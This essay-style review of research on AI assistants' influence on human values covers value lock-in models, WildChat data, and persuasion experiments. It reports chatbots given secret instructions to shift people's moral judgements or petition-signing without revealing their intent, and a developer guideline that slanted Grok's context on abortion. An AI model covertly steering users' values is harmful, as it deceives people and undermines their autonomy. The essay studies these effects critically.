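The model also assumes that every drift in values is worth following, which the paper lists as a limitation. If a society were coming to accept the removal of some group's rights, assistants that kept people closer to their older values would do good. An AI with a lag of 0.24 would have slowed the spread of both eugenics and opposition to slavery.

The paper's proposed solution has the same difficulty. Its adaptive assistant weakens its pull when the user falls far behind E and strengthens it again once she has caught up, so it needs to know where E is. In 1787, it would have needed to know already both that Britons were moving towards abolition and that they ought to be.

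Developers also give assistants values of their own, such as a written list of principles. The paper represents these values as a fixed point that draws every assistant's M towards it. For example, two groups that never meet might have best values of +1 and −1, with the principles at 0. If α and λ are both 0.1 and the principles pull on M as strongly as the user does, the groups end up at +0.5 and −0.5, half as far apart as their best values are. Unlike the lag, this effect does not fade when the environment stops changing.

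### Learning from people the AI has already influenced

Developers train new models on what people write, and people increasingly write after talking to older models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* models this loop as a group of people trying to estimate an unknown number. Each person makes noisy measurements and consults an AI that has averaged everyone's beliefs. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their opinions, so they count those opinions twice, and then again each time the AI learns from their updated beliefs and they consult it.

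Whether this does lasting harm depends on the number of people multiplied by how much the AI trusts each of them and by how much they trust the AI. If the product is above 1, the group is certain to settle on a wrong answer; otherwise it finds the right one. With 100 people and both levels of trust at 0.2, the product is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, so even advice that people trust little could be enough to cause lasting harm. The paper adds that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows, so the product need not be large even for a whole country.

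The researchers also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an expert who read everyone's opinions and announced a summary, and the 100 then revised their views. On each of four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, opinions ended up bunched near one end of the scale. On one topic, opinions began in two opposing camps, with an average near the middle, and finished around 0.9 out of 1 after 200 rounds.

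Much of this follows from the set-up. The researchers told the simulated people how far to trust the expert and gave them no new outside evidence. All 100 were copies of one model, so they may have reached agreement more easily than 100 real people would. The simulation shows how a minority view could disappear through repeated averaging, but not how likely this is.

For evidence from real users, the researchers used WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, picked out the 2.5% most related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied these were. The trend in variety turned downward at all three of the site's switches to a new version of GPT that they could test. Other causes of declining variety, such as a gradual change in who used the site, would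 be unlikely to take effect on exactly those dates.

The rest of the evidence is less clear. Over the whole period, the variety of value-laden concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after new versions came out, but only two of the drops were statistically significant. The researchers say they do not know why the drops occurred. For instance, a new version might be better at certain tasks, and people might start using it mostly for those. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of ways to study people's use of AI over time, notes that chat logs are realistic but not designed to show cause and effect.

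Variety of concepts is also an indirect measure of values. A user who stops asking a chatbot about religion may be as devout as before. And a loss of variety is not always bad, since a public united against slavery would have less varied opinions than one still arguing about it.

### How long a conversation's effect lasts

Experiments can establish causes more firmly than chat logs. Two experiments from 2026 measured how long a chatbot's influence on moral views lasted. The influence was still present after two weeks in one, but disappeared within minutes in the other.

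In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 people, with an average age of 23, through the University of Hong Kong. Each participant read eight short accounts of bad behaviour, such as a manager who promotes a relative despite her poor work, and rated how immoral the behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 9. After four of the accounts, they discussed the case for five minutes with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. After the other four, they chatted about something neutral, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Forty-seven participants rated the same eight cases again 14–16 days later.

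| | Before | Just after | 14–16 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The shifts in moral judgement had not faded after two weeks. Views on how much punishment people deserved changed less consistently, and by then showed no overall effect. Participants found the persuasive chatbot and the neutral one about equally convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them.

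Some of the shift at two weeks would probably have happened anyway, because high and low ratings tend to drift towards the middle of the scale when people repeat them, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle. Teng and colleagues checked for this drift using the cases that people had rated above 5 but not discussed. Those ratings barely moved at first, so drift does not explain the immediate effect, but they had fallen significantly by the follow-up. The neutral chats also gave people no chance to think about the case, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of five more minutes of thought.

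Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested AI that was not meant to persuade anyone. In a preregistered experiment, 200 American adults gave written advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether someone should take a better job in another city when their partner wants to stay. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told these models to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend anything or advocate any values. The other 50 read a fixed, AI-written text that set out the considerations. After each dilemma, participants rated on a six-point scale how much various descriptions of people resembled them.

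Compared with the readers, those who talked to an AI gave more priority to personal values such as achievement and independence, relative to social ones such as tradition and care for others. The shift was 0.31–0.43 points, depending on the model. Most of it came from a higher rating for personal success, and people reported little decline in their concern for others. A few minutes later, on the third dilemma, which everyone did without AI, the difference was between −0.06 and 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. The conversations took about four minutes longer than reading, so extra time to think may explain part of the effect.

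The two results conflict less than they seem, because the experiments measured different things. The Hong Kong chatbot argued for a verdict on a particular case, and the researchers later asked about the same case. People could have kept the verdict, or remembered their last answer, without changing how much they valued fairness. In the American study, researchers asked about general priorities, with new questions and a new dilemma each time, so they would have missed a lasting change of mind about the job in another city. Neither experiment showed a lasting change in the kind of broad value that θ is supposed to represent.

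Other evidence on how long the effects last is also mixed. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), the effects of a single conversation did not last. But Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short dialogues with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average for at least two months. Those dialogues were about facts, and someone who has seen good evidence against a theory has a reason not to return to it.

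A brief shift can still have lasting results if people make decisions during it. Someone who consults an assistant before each difficult choice might give a little more weight to personal success every time, yet a survey a week later would find her values unchanged. If an AI that is trying to learn θ asks people about their priorities just after talking to them, it will mistake its own temporary effect for their values. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring people's values before a conversation or after a delay. Anyone enforcing a cap on AI influence would have to decide which of these measurements to use.

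### Whether dissenters could use the same power

Campaigns, like governments and companies, could use AI to persuade people. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to British adults about real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform, asylum seekers' right to work and the treatment of pigs. In two experiments with 14,779 people in total, a conversation of about seven minutes increased the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one and 19.7 in the other, compared with a chat about a non-political topic. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a petition website.

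The AI increased signing mostly among people who already supported the cause and changed opinions mostly among those who did not, so these seem to be separate effects. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the least effective way to get signatures. The AI mostly led existing supporters to act on a view they already held, as the climate march in Berlin seems to have done for passers-by. Once campaigns can produce signatures this easily, a large petition becomes weaker evidence of what the public wants.

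These figures probably overstate what a campaign could achieve. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part, but a movement would have to persuade strangers to spend seven minutes talking to its chatbot. Signing a petition is also easier than joining a boycott or a strike, so the results may not hold for those. The AI had instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade people, so this kind of help would do badly on Ammann's test of whether people direct the change themselves. The petitions also already existed, so the experiments do not show whether an AI could have helped Carmita Wood and the women she met to find a name for what had happened to them.

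AI could also protect people who are afraid to disagree. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) describes a system for group decisions in which a member can privately send an objection to an AI, which then argues for it as though the view were its own. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) combines such anonymous messages with counterarguments that the AI generates itself. Such a system could reduce preference falsification by making it less risky to be honest.

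An objection from an AI might not start a protest, because it does not show anyone that a colleague agrees with them. Someone who would protest only after seeing one other person do so would stay silent. An AI that reported how many colleagues had privately objected would be more useful to dissenters, if those colleagues trusted it with their names.

Dissenters also seldom control the assistants that most people use. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined a feature on the social network X in which its AI model, Grok, explains a post. On abortion, the context Grok supplied agreed with pro-life posts more often than with pro-choice posts. They traced the difference to one guideline in X's instructions for Grok.
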